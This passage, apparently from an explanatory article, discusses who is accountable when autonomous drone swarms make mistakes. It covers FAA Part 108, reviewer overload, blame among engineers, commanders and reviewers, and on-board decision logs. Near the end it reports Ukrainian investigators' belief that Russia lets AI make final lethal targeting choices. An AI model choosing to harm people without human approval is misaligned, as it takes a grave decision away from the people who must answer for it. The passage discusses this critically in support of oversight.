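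In August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, one person could oversee several highly automated drones, and most of the responsibility would move from an individual pilot to the organisation running the flights, which would fit the way delivery companies already work. Permission to supervise a fleet in this way would not give the drones authority over grave decisions, such as whether to harm someone.

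### Who answers for a mistake?

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. This is right, because a program can't stand trial or compensate a victim, but it doesn't settle which person should be held responsible.

Suppose one of the 500 drones attacks a civilian vehicle. An engineer set the filter's threshold, and a commander chose the area and assigned only 13 reviewers. A technician missed a faulty camera. The reviewer had 15 seconds to judge a blurred image labeled "military". Verbruggen warns that using many networked machines can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels it. The opposite danger is that everyone blames the reviewer, who had the least power to change the system. Verbruggen considers full human accountability essential but asks whether it is fair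 to place that burden on someone struggling to control the weapon.

Responsibility for a mistake should fall on whoever had the power to prevent it. A reviewer who ignores a clear image of a school bus should answer for that. But if commanders know that 13 people can't review the reports properly and launch the swarm anyway, most of the blame is theirs. Blaming the reviewers instead would give commanders little reason to hire more of them or arm fewer drones. The state is also responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whichever individual was at fault.

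The Cove, an Australian Army publication, finds three different policy wordings on human control among Australia's coalition partners. If allies shared a swarm, with one country supplying the drones, another drawing the area and a third reviewing the targets, they would also need to agree in advance on what each person's approval means.

None of this works without records. In July 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators had to rely on the wreckage to work out how the target was chosen, and they believe that Russia lets AI make the final choice, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times. A force that wants to be accountable can have each drone log what it detected, what it proposed and who approved it,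 and send the important entries to its operators before it acts, because a log stored only on board may be lost with the drone.
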